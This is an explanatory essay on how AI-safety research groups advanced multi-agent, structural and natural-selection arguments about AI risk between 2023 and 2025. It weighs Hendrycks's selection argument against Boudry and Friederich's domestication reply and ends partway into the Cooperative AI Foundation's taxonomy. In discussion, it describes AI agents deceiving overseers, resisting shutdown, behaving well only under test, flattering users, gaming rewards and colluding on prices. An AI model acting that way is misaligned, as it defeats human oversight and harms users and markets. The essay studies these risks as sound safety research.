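# How research groups brought multi-agent and selection risk into mainstream AI safety, 2023–2025

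## What are structural and selection arguments, and who took them up?

Structural and selection arguments hold that artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting harm even if every AI system does what its owner wants. In a structural argument, the harm comes from how a technology changes incentives and institutions. In a selection argument, it comes from harmful traits that spread because developers and users keep, copy or adopt the systems (or firms) that have them more often than those that don't. Most AI safety research has instead dealt with the worry that a single powerful system might pursue the wrong goal. Between 2023 and 2025, the Center for AI Safety, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague pressed structural and selection arguments. So did a loose set of academics who study evolution and complex systems, meaning systems of many interacting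 parts whose overall behaviour nobody can work out by studying each part alone.

### When every system does what its owner wants

Single-agent alignment is the problem of making one AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define alignment in nearly the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and add that some writers also require an aligned system to do good. Under the first definition, which is now more common, a system can be aligned and still help its owner win a ruinous race. If alignment also requires doing good, that system is misaligned, and the arguments above only show that alignment is hard.

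Suppose two online pharmacies each use an AI assistant to approve repeat prescriptions. At each firm, a pharmacist rechecks every approval for dangerous drug combinations, which adds a day to delivery. If one firm drops the recheck, it can deliver the same day, and customers switch to it. The other firm then drops its recheck to win them back. With invented profit figures, each firm earns 3 while both keep the recheck. If only one drops it, that firm earns 4 and its slower rival earns 1. Once both have dropped it, they earn 2 each, because neither is faster than the other and both pay out more for mistakes.

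Each firm does better by dropping the check, whether its rival keeps it (4 instead of 3) or drops it (2 instead of 1). So both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a social dilemma. The patients, whose outcomes these payoffs leave out, probably fare worst. Both assistants are doing what their owners asked, approving prescriptions at an error rate the owners accepted. More accurate assistants would certainly help, but the two firms would then face the same temptation over the next safeguard.

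Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, discuss a real case that matches part of this story, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Rivalry therefore helped to remove a safety check, but the case does not show a rival removing its own check in response, and some of the pressure came from inside the company.

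### Multi-agent, structural and selection claims

Writers often run three claims together here, and the pharmacies can help to pull them apart.

A multi-agent risk is one that arises, or becomes much harder to handle, because several AI systems interact. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. The two prescription assistants never interact, so they pose no multi-agent risk. But if each firm also had a purchasing agent that watched the wholesale market, one agent might detect falling stocks of an antibiotic and order early. The other might treat that order as evidence of a shortage and order more, and within an hour the two could cause the shortage they were meant to guard against. A real example from financial markets is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human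 Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, attribute to the trading algorithms of competing parties.

Structural risk requires no interaction between AI systems, and AI need not be present when the harm occurs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it much easier to track another country's missiles and submarines, a state that fears losing its ability to strike back has a reason to escalate first in a crisis. The war that follows might involve no AI. Their test for such cases is whether the level of risk would stay about the same if any one person or firm behaved better. If it would, blaming a careless engineer or a malicious user misses most of the problem. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Existing institutions and incentives in turn influence the design of AI systems, as at Uber.

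The boundaries of structural risk are unclear. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, AI risks were usually classed as *accident* or *misuse*. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that draws on their work, repeats the complaint that these two categories miss a great deal. But most real failures mix bad intent, incompetence and bad incentives, and nobody has a good rule for deciding when a failure is *mostly* due to incentives. It is probably better to ask what part structure played in each failure than to treat structural risk as a third category.

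A selection claim describes how a population changes over time. Suppose several hundred pharmacies choose among dozens of assistants, dropping the ones that refuse many orders and copying the settings of the ones that approve quickly. After a few years permissive assistants dominate, although perhaps no pharmacist decided that approvals should become laxer. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a far more ambitious claim of the same kind, that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, in the sense of having little regard for humans. In one of his illustrations, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than an agent that may never break the law, so it will generally do better, and firms will tend to adopt it. Whether natural selection applies to AI depends on whether AI meets the Lewontin conditions (variation, retention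 and differential fitness).

In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues distinguish selection from competitive pressure, where rivalry pushes a firm to cut costs or safeguards, because competitive pressure can exist even where adaptation is impossible. The original pair of pharmacies faced competitive pressure but not selection, since both firms survived and nobody replaced or copied anything because of its results. Selection can also occur without much rivalry between firms, for example if users keep whichever assistant flatters them.

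These distinctions affect both what counts as evidence and which remedies would work. An experimenter can test a multi-agent claim by putting systems together and observing how they interact. Testing a structural claim requires history and social science. Testing a selection claim requires finding out which systems people actually keep and copy, and whether they do so because of the harmful trait. Joint testing of the two purchasing agents might well reveal the ordering spiral, but it would not fix the dropped recheck, which needs a rule that binds both firms.

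### What existed at the start of 2023

Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier paper, Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), as the work most similar to their own. Manheim lists five ways in which systems that optimise a measurable target can go wrong together, from accidental steering to hacking another system's goals. In his first model, each agent *i* can raise a shared quantity by an amount αᵢ, which helps until the total passes a threshold *a* and does damage after that. Every αᵢ is smaller than *a* but their sum is larger, so the agents can cause damage together even though none can do so alone. Manheim complained that safety researchers had not yet made such failures a focus. He also accepted the arguments that a single dominant AI was a more important source of existential risk, which is a fair indication of opinion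 at the time.

Critch and Krueger made the same complaint in different terms. They classified delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved, from "single/single" (one person delegating to one system) to "multi/multi" (many people delegating to many systems). Technical safety research, they wrote, had dealt mainly with single/single delegation. They thought this focus could mislead, because once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to replicate it. They declined to predict whether people would then manage to coordinate without special technical preparation, citing the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a hopeful example and the flash crash as a worrying one. They argued only that it was wise to prepare. Even so, 12 of their 29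 research directions concern single/single delegation and only 4 concern multi/multi.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) was more optimistic. It proposed a new field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare through better understanding, communication, commitments and institutions. A late chapter covers risks such as exclusion and coercion. By contrast, Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focused on avoiding conflict between extremely powerful AI systems. The Center had an unusual motive for this work. It aims to reduce risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and it considers conflict among the most important routes to such suffering.

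Counting Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, the multi-agent and structural claims were both in print well before 2023. The selection claim seems to have been the least developed. Critch and Krueger mention only in passing that a selection process might favour systems that hide dangerous capabilities.

### The groups

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the selection paper described above. Later in 2023 he and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Hammond and colleagues think the evolutionary thinking in the *Overview* is mainly about competitive pressure on firms and states.

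The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. It lists 11 staff and 6 trustees and has a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. It also runs seminars and plans to continue a workshop series that began in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its 2025 report, by Hammond and colleagues, is a taxonomy of multi-agent risks.

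The Alignment of Complex Systems group started in 2022 at Charles University in Prague, inside the Center for Theoretical Studies, a small interdisciplinary institute, with a non-profit alongside to pay salaries and give it some flexibility. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed its core. The group set out to study what happens when aligning one AI system with its makers is strongly tied to similar problems, such as those between companies and governments. Its best-known paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, is about humans losing influence over economies, cultures and states as these come to need people less.

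The academics have no common organisation. They include The Anh Han at Teesside University, Wolfram Barfuss at Bonn, Georgios Piliouras at both the Singapore University of Technology and Design and Google DeepMind, Iyad Rahwan at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh at Carnegie Mellon. Han works on evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when success depends on what others do. The academics' publications include *Machine Culture* (2023), by Brinkmann and colleagues, on cultural evolution in a world with intelligent machines, and Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), on harms that accumulate rather than arrive all at once.

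| Year | Who | Publication | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Alignment of Complex Systems group | Statement of its research programme | Multi-agent |
| 2023 | Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Selection |
| 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues (Center for AI Safety) | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Structural, among others |
| 2023 | Brinkmann and colleagues (academics) | *Machine Culture* | Selection |
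| 2024 | Kasirzadeh (academic) | *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Structural |
| 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues (Alignment of Complex Systems group) | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Structural |
| 2025 | Hammond and colleagues (Cooperative AI Foundation) | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Multi-agent |

These people are professionally connected, so citations among them are weak evidence that an idea has spread. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote two of the precursors, and Clifton are both trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and all five academics named above co-wrote the Foundation's report.

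### What would count as mainstream

Mainstream AI safety means work in leading machine-learning venues, government reports, large funding programmes and the safety teams of AI companies. An argument is respectable if people outside the group that made it think it is worth reviewing, funding or testing, even if they disagree with it. Readers can check for four signs that an argument is respectable in this sense.

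The most straightforward evidence of mainstream uptake is a peer-reviewed paper in a journal or the main programme of a conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report does not count because the Foundation issued it itself, as its Technical Report #1. Government documents count if they name a multi-agent, structural or selection risk, and count for more if they trace it to one of these groups or require somebody to act on it. Funding programmes count if the money comes from funders who did not already back the groups. Hammond and colleagues cite funding from the British agency ARIA and the American National Science Foundation, but also from the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose own grants are not evidence that it has persuaded anyone else. Company research means work that a company publishes or tests that it runs. The 2025 report lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation for seven authors,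 but states that authorship implies no endorsement by an employer.

Cooperative AI already had some mainstream support by 2021. Dafoe and seven colleagues wrote their 2020 paper for a NeurIPS workshop, and seven of the eight worked at DeepMind at the time. In 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors made the case for cooperative AI in *Nature*. But academia and industry had by then accepted the hope that machines could learn to cooperate much more than the fear of what might happen if they did not.

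## What did the Center for AI Safety argue from natural selection, and does it hold?

Dan Hendrycks released the Center for AI Safety's selection argument in March 2023, in a paper for a wide audience rather than the machine-learning researchers he usually addresses. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their own future.

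The argument depends heavily on the word "may". Hendrycks opens his lecture slides on the paper with the stronger claim that natural selection *will* dominate and advanced AIs *will* be selfish, but he returns to "may" when he lists the premises.

Hendrycks introduces the argument with two stories. In the optimistic one, a laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it cheaply enough that nobody bothers to build a rival. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly every advanced AI. In the other story, many companies adapt many different agents to their own needs. Staff check the agents' work carefully at first but stop after months without a mistake. The companies then give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, and eventually AIs design their own successors. Hendrycks thinks the first story is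 highly improbable and calls the second speculative. The main difference between them is competition. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent natural selection from taking hold.

Older accounts of AI risk usually feature one very powerful system whose training has gone wrong, such as an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Hendrycks doubts that a paperclip maximiser would succeed against rivals that aren't fixated on one goal. He also thinks his argument is less speculative, because it doesn't depend on a particular accident in training. In his account, natural selection is certain to occur given a few basic conditions, and only its strength is uncertain.

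### How AIs meet the Lewontin conditions

Those conditions come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who published them in 1970.

*Variation* means that the individuals in a population differ. Hendrycks expects many different AIs because users will want agents suited to their own work, several agents can work in parallel, and a group of varied models usually makes better predictions than a single model. He argues that the benefits of variety would not give AIs a reason to keep humans around, because a jury may well be more accurate than one expert, but not if it mixes adults and toddlers.

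*Retention* requires only that later versions somewhat resemble earlier ones, which can happen without anything like biological reproduction. Developers copy and modify existing models, and they reuse successful designs and datasets even when they train a new model from scratch. AIs can also imitate other AIs.

*Differential fitness* means that some variants spread faster than others. Accurate and cheap AIs will spread, but so may AIs that only appear useful. If people reward a model for answers they believe to be right, the model may learn to tell them what they already believe. Hendrycks also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and one so integrated into a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to keep the second one.

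Hendrycks compares three generations of software as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. Researchers adopted deep learning because it worked better, so the comparison is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will end up with agents that deceive people or resist being switched off.

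AI development meets all three conditions, as Hendrycks claims, but so do many harmless things. His table of examples includes languages, musical genres, car designs and legal systems. According to the table, legal systems tend to survive if they are fair and efficient, and regulations can affect which car designs do well. So we cannot tell from the conditions alone whether the traits that spread will be harmful. Hendrycks points out that a car design is not an agent and that political parties cannot exist without people, whereas AIs might one day compete with humans directly. That is a good reason to worry more about harmful selection among AIs than among cars, but it does not make it more likely.

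In an appendix he gives a more exact version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that a trait be partly *responsible* for the success of the individuals that have it. Suppose the cheapest assistant on the market also flatters its users, but customers buy it only for the price. Flattery will spread as the assistant sells, but the developer could remove it without losing a sale. If customers buy the assistant because it flatters them, removing the flattery will cost the developer money, and rivals will have a reason to offer flattering assistants of their own.

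### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it tends to spread its own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, but they don't need to understand this to do it.

Under this definition, an AI that takes over a clerk's job is often selfish, even if it is unaware that it is replacing anyone. The same is true of a chatbot so charming that its users would be outraged to lose it, and of an AI that helps engineers build a more capable successor that they understand less well. An AI that helps other AIs but not humans also counts as selfish.

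The broad definition of selfishness makes the conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. Ordinary bookkeeping software has presumably put some clerks out of work, but few people worry that it is selfish. Elsewhere Hendrycks means something much stronger, since he expects the most influential agents to deceive their overseers, resist deactivation and have no motivation to cooperate with humans. Competition could easily favour AIs that replace workers, but he needs a further argument about what owners notice and tolerate to show that it would favour AIs that deceive them.

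### Why reciprocity, kinship and morality might not protect people

Natural selection has produced plenty of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and in some chains of bacteria about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms behind such behaviour and concludes that most would not make AIs altruistic toward humans.

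Under reciprocity, one individual helps another because it expects help in return, or because a good reputation will bring help from others. This works only while both sides have something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks far more capable AIs would have just as little reason to cooperate with us. The AIs might still reciprocate with one another.

Kinship can favour altruism because relatives share much of their inherited information. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping a relative spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is their relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between a human and an AI, *r* is close to zero, so almost no benefit would be large enough. The paper states this rule backwards, but the error doesn't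 affect the conclusion. AIs have far more in common with each other than with humans, so kinship might lead them to favour other AIs over humans. Competition between groups would not favour altruism towards humans either, if AI-only groups did better than mixed ones.

Hendrycks argues that the greater morality some people hope for in more intelligent AIs would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, might replace humans with happier digital minds because humans take up too much space and energy. An AI that followed Kant would refuse to kill or lie to people but might not care whether their lives went well.

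Hendrycks's case against relying on morality is convincing. His argument about reciprocity is weaker because it applies only to AIs that no longer need people to supply their electricity, build their chips, pay for their services or permit them to run. Until then, people can refuse to run an AI they dislike, whereas ravens have no such power over us. Hendrycks expects competition to push people into handing over these powers one by one. His reciprocity argument therefore depends on his other premise, that natural selection will overpower human preferences about which AIs should exist.

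### The Price equation

Hendrycks supports his use of Darwinism outside biology with an equation that George Price published in 1970. He describes it without writing it out. In its usual form it is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is how much of some trait agent *i* has, and wᵢ is the number of copies it leaves in the next round. The average number of copies is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average level of the trait. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term is the average difference in the trait between agents and their copies, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves. The equation follows from how its terms are defined, so it holds for any population. As Hendrycks notes, it doesn't refer to genes or biology. But because it holds whichever traits spread, we can't use it to predict which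 ones will spread among AIs.

Suppose there are 100 agents. Fifty are lax, meaning they will break a rule if nobody is likely to notice, and fifty are strict. Each lax agent has a z of 1 and each strict agent a z of 0, so the average of z is the lax share. Lax agents get slightly more done, so companies make 1.2 copies of each lax agent for every 1.0 of each strict one, perhaps without ever wanting a lax agent. The average number of copies is 1.1, and the covariance is 0.6 − (1.1 × 0.5) = 0.05. If every copy is exact, the last term is zero, and the lax share rises in one round by 0.05 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten rounds there are about 6.2 lax agents (1.2¹⁰) for every strict one, a share of about 86%.

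If developers find and correct one in ten lax copies each round, the last term is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06 when half the agents are lax, which slightly outweighs the 0.05 from selection. The lax share falls to about 49% and keeps falling until it settles at 40%, where the two terms cancel. Correcting more than one in six lax copies eventually removes the trait, because each lax agent then leaves fewer than one lax copy on average, while each strict agent leaves at least one strict copy. If companies copied each lax agent twice as often as each strict one, developers would have to correct more than half of the lax copies to remove the trait.

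Everything so far assumes that companies prefer lax agents. If companies dislike scandals and make only 0.9 copies of each lax agent, the lax share falls from 50% to about 26% in ten rounds, even if developers correct nothing. Dog breeders do much the same when they refuse to breed from animals that bite. The Lewontin conditions hold in both versions, and only the preferences of the people making the copies change.

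The outcome is worse if some laxity escapes detection. Suppose developers correct one in five of the lax copies they detect, which would be enough to eliminate the trait if they detected every one. But one of the original 100 agents is lax in a way their tests miss, its copies inherit this, and the other 99 are strict. With the original advantage of 1.2 to 1.0, its descendants make up about half the population after 25 rounds and about 94% after 40.

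The dispute is mostly about whether people can see the harmful trait, object to it, and remain free to act despite competition. Human choice works like selective breeding if the answers are yes, but it may work much like blind selection if they are no, even though a person approves every copy.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Some of the remedies Hendrycks proposes would correct or expose bad agents, and others would make them less profitable. He thinks each has weaknesses and that using several together is best.

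He begins with training objectives, which reward some behaviour and punish the rest, and are hard to get right. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to score well by circling the same three targets, though it crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race. To avoid committing an AI to one flawed goal, he suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates for rival moral theories. If people thought utilitarianism 40% likely to be correct, it would get 40% of the delegates, and they would bargain with the others. But an agent can also behave well only while somebody is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers similarly wrote software that changed how an engine ran during emissions tests.

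Developers might therefore look inside the system. If they could make an AI report its beliefs honestly, they could ask it about its plans. Hendrycks warns that selection might favour self-deception, so that an AI sincerely reports a dangerous plan as safe. He has more hope for an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and for neural networks that inspect other neural networks. He admits that both might also fail under evolutionary pressure or because the systems are too complex.

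The most unusual institution he proposes is an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would act against any AI that tried to seize power. It would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people. People could try to design its members to depend on human wellbeing, but competition would favour AIs without this dependence. He also recommends regulation like that of American aviation, where deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% over two decades.

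Hendrycks ends with three recommendations. Society should support safety research that would help to "cull unsafe AI agents", refuse to give AIs rights for the next several decades, and persuade companies and nations to cooperate so closely that competitive pressures disappear. Only cooperation would remove the cause of the selection he describes, and he says the least about how to achieve it. The other two recommendations assume that people can still decide which AIs survive. That assumption is hard to reconcile with his view that humans are in control in name only, unless he means that our control is real but temporary.

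### Breeding or blind selection?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry of Ghent University and Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen wrote the most developed reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, which *Philosophical Studies* published in September 2024. They accept that AI development can meet the Lewontin conditions but deny that this makes selfish AIs likely. In a forum post titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry recalls that he set out to disprove a terrifying prediction and says that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

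Boudry and Friederich first argue that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Farmers breeding gentler cattle meet them, and so do lions hunting prey. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit small random changes from a few parents, and their surroundings blindly determine which of them reproduce. AI development differs on nearly every count. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, engineers replace whole designs at once, and people with some foresight choose which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich think this last difference is the most important.

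They compare AI development to domestication, in which humans control reproduction. Wild animals generally do better if they look after themselves. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and they often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. People choose cocker spaniels because they find them cute, and it is pointless to describe this as the genes for floppy ears manipulating us into copying them.

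On this basis they accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses the minimal definition, which covers breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, but then predicts that AIs will be selfish based on what happens under blind selection. The accusation is fair. In terms of the Price equation, Hendrycks has shown that some traits will covary with success, but not that selfishness will be one of them.

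Hendrycks anticipates some of this in his appendix. He replies that people rarely select the AIs they would like, because they have to select the ones that keep them in business. If one company refuses to use lax agents, another will use them and take its customers. People may also not discover a system's bad traits until they depend on it. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and thinks nearly all industrial AI development could count as natural selection.

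This is a good reply to anyone who thinks developers can breed whatever they like. But it does not show that competition will favour selfishness, because what sells depends on customers and the law. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite intense commercial and national rivalry. Airlines compete partly on their reputation for safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

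But airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in the safety of what they buy. When the person who buys an AI is not the person it harms, customers' preferences may give no protection, and safety then depends on regulation and liability. Even aviation has had serious lapses. Hendrycks and two colleagues argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that Boeing tested a new flight-control system inadequately because it was rushing to compete with Airbus. Two crashes followed within months and killed 346 people. Competition seems compatible with both safe and unsafe products, and Boudry and Friederich claim only that it *need not* erode safety.

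Boudry and Friederich also admit two differences between AI and these older technologies. AI has too many uses for regulators to draw up a short list of ways it might fail, as they can for a nuclear reactor, and engineers do not fully understand how deep-learning systems work. But Boudry and Friederich argue that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, although domesticated potatoes sometimes turned poisonous. They conclude that neither difference makes selection blind.

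They probably give too little weight to the opacity of AI agents. A breeder can notice that a dog bites without understanding its genes, but a developer who cannot tell a lax agent from a strict one cannot select between them, however much foresight the developer has.

Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right about an AI that plans to deceive its developers, but the hidden agent in the worked case only had to misbehave in situations the tests did not cover. Hendrycks makes a similar point with the killdeer, a bird that, without malice, pretends to be injured to lure predators away from its nest. Boudry and Friederich's other objection is harder to answer. For selfishness to build up through selection, developers would have to miss it, or fail to respond effectively,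 over many generations of AI systems. In the worked case, the hidden agents took 25 rounds to reach half the population, and somebody might well notice a few unexplained disasters in that time.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. An army could breed AIs to be lethal, just as people have bred dangerous fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Their reassurance depends on people keeping control of how AIs reproduce, and in 2024 they could argue that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself.

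They suggest that even without human control, superintelligent AIs would plan their own development rather than leave it to blind evolution. Hendrycks's idea of "fitness convergence" is a possible answer. If AIs can edit their own values and still have to compete, those that care about anything besides spreading will tend to lose to those that care only about spreading. Foresight would help them avoid this only if they could also agree to stop competing. In either case, people would no longer choose how AIs develop.

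### Replies from machine learning and biology

Boudry and Friederich cite several machine-learning researchers who had taken sides on this question before Hendrycks wrote his paper. In 2019 Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun saw no reason to expect AIs to seek dominance, since AIs would not be products of natural selection. Hendrycks would answer that selection begins as soon as people copy some AIs more than others. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was closer to Hendrycks's view. In conversations recorded between 2016 and 2019, he warned that if people programmed AIs badly, natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first.

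Pedro Domingos made the case for domestication in 2015, writing that a learning system that failed to do what we want would soon die out, while those that served us slightly better would multiply. This is plausible if "we" are the people who pay for the system and can tell whether it serves us. But such a system can still harm other people, as when a recommendation algorithm benefits a platform by keeping teenagers scrolling until three in the morning.

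Evolutionary biologists joined the argument in 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they see self-improving learning rules and agents that deploy themselves as steps in this direction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where some of the work was done, says that people will probably select such systems for cognitive capacity, as measured by benchmarks, and that this may weaken control. That would be a problem even under domestication, since breeders who select for one trait may get others they did not intend.

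Müller and his colleagues accept that breeder-like control would make catastrophe less likely, as the South African site Stuff reports, but they think an evolvable AI could still escape. They also suggest that a language model might work out what abilities it needs to replicate, then find and add the necessary code. Its variation would then be directed rather than random. Boudry and Friederich think directed variation makes a process less Darwinian, but in this case it would also make escape easier.

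Boudry has also written a reply to this paper. Its title is "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat", according to prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures that works in computers as well as in living things. He is more sceptical of the rival argument, that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to preserve itself. In practice, the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Müller and his colleagues want safeguards on replication, and Boudry and Friederich think humans must keep control of AI reproduction.

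Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, also evolutionary biologists, question whether humans and AIs must be competitors. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes their idea that the two could come to function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once fused to form complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination. Hendrycks considers a looser partnership, like the one between corals and the algae that live in them, and doubts that it would last once humans slowed AIs down. Even a lasting union might not be good for humans. The microbes that became mitochondria have survived for more than a billion years, but they lost most of their genes and nearly all their independence.

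### The argument as part of an AI race

Three months after his paper, Hendrycks and two colleagues included a shorter version of its argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It comes near the end of a chapter on AI races, after sections on military and corporate competition. They present it as a way to "re-frame" the trends described in those sections. The examples that precede it include the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Ford Pinto and the Bhopal gas disaster, none of which requires evolutionary theory to explain.

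They kept the two premises, the Lewontin conditions and the behavioural definition of selfishness, along with the warning that humans could become a "second-class species". They shortened the explanation of each Lewontin condition to about a sentence and removed the discussions of kinship, moral reasoning, the moral parliament and the AI Leviathan from this section.

The Center for AI Safety also added an everyday example of selection. Social media platforms keep and refine the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest, which leads to "survival of the most addictive". This is a better illustration than Deep Blue because the harmful trait is the reason the format spreads. The Center also asks the reader to imagine new humans who never die of old age, think 30% faster each year and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars. Such a species would end up with more influence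 than ours, but the comparison assumes that the newcomers control their own reproduction, which is the point in dispute.

The reply to the domestication objection has moved from an appendix into the main text, under a heading about humans' "nominal influence" over AI selection. Its main evidence is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees later left to found Anthropic, which then decided that it too had to sell products. Hendrycks and his colleagues conclude that such safety-minded values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

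Two companies are weak evidence for that conclusion, and neither had gone out of business. Both changed course because they needed money to keep up with rivals, which is competitive pressure as the first section defined it. The example doesn't show that selfish models spread faster than unselfish ones, because it concerns how companies behave, not which models they kept.

The new setting nevertheless makes the argument easier to defend. Hendrycks and his colleagues think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be a failure to stop the races through cooperation. A race can lead companies to skip tests or armies to automate retaliation even if no AI ever becomes selfish, so Boudry and Friederich's objection barely applies. The remedies have changed accordingly and now include safety regulation, human oversight of important decisions and international coordination.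 The three write that regulations should give a competitive advantage only to companies with higher safety standards. In the worked case, that would mean getting companies to copy lax agents less than others.

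## What did the Cooperative AI Foundation's report claim and show?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 report starts from the ways groups of AI agents can fail and treats selection as one of seven causes, whereas Hendrycks started from natural selection alone and asked where it would lead. In the report, Hammond and colleagues claim that multi-agent risks differ from those of single systems, that researchers have neglected them, and that developers will miss them if they keep testing each system alone. They support these claims with thirteen case studies, most of them from history or other people's research and three from their own experiments.

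### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The taxonomy begins by asking whether the agents want the same thing, and whether we want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents have exactly the same objective and still fail to achieve it. Members of a relay team share an objective in this sense if they care only that the team wins, but two runners who each want the gold medal do not. People rarely share an objective so completely, but a company can easily give ten AI agents the same one.

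*Conflict* happens between agents whose objectives differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse (economists call such an outcome Pareto inefficient). Wars and lawsuits usually count, and so does overfishing. The two pharmacies that dropped a safety check are also an example, although they were firms, not AI agents. The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models on problems of this kind, in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, grazed a common pasture or managed pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

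*Collusion* is cooperation that we don't want, as when competing sellers keep prices high. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues think the software learned to collude. This is plausible, because two sellers can keep prices up more easily than five, but we can't tell from the margins alone how the software raised them.

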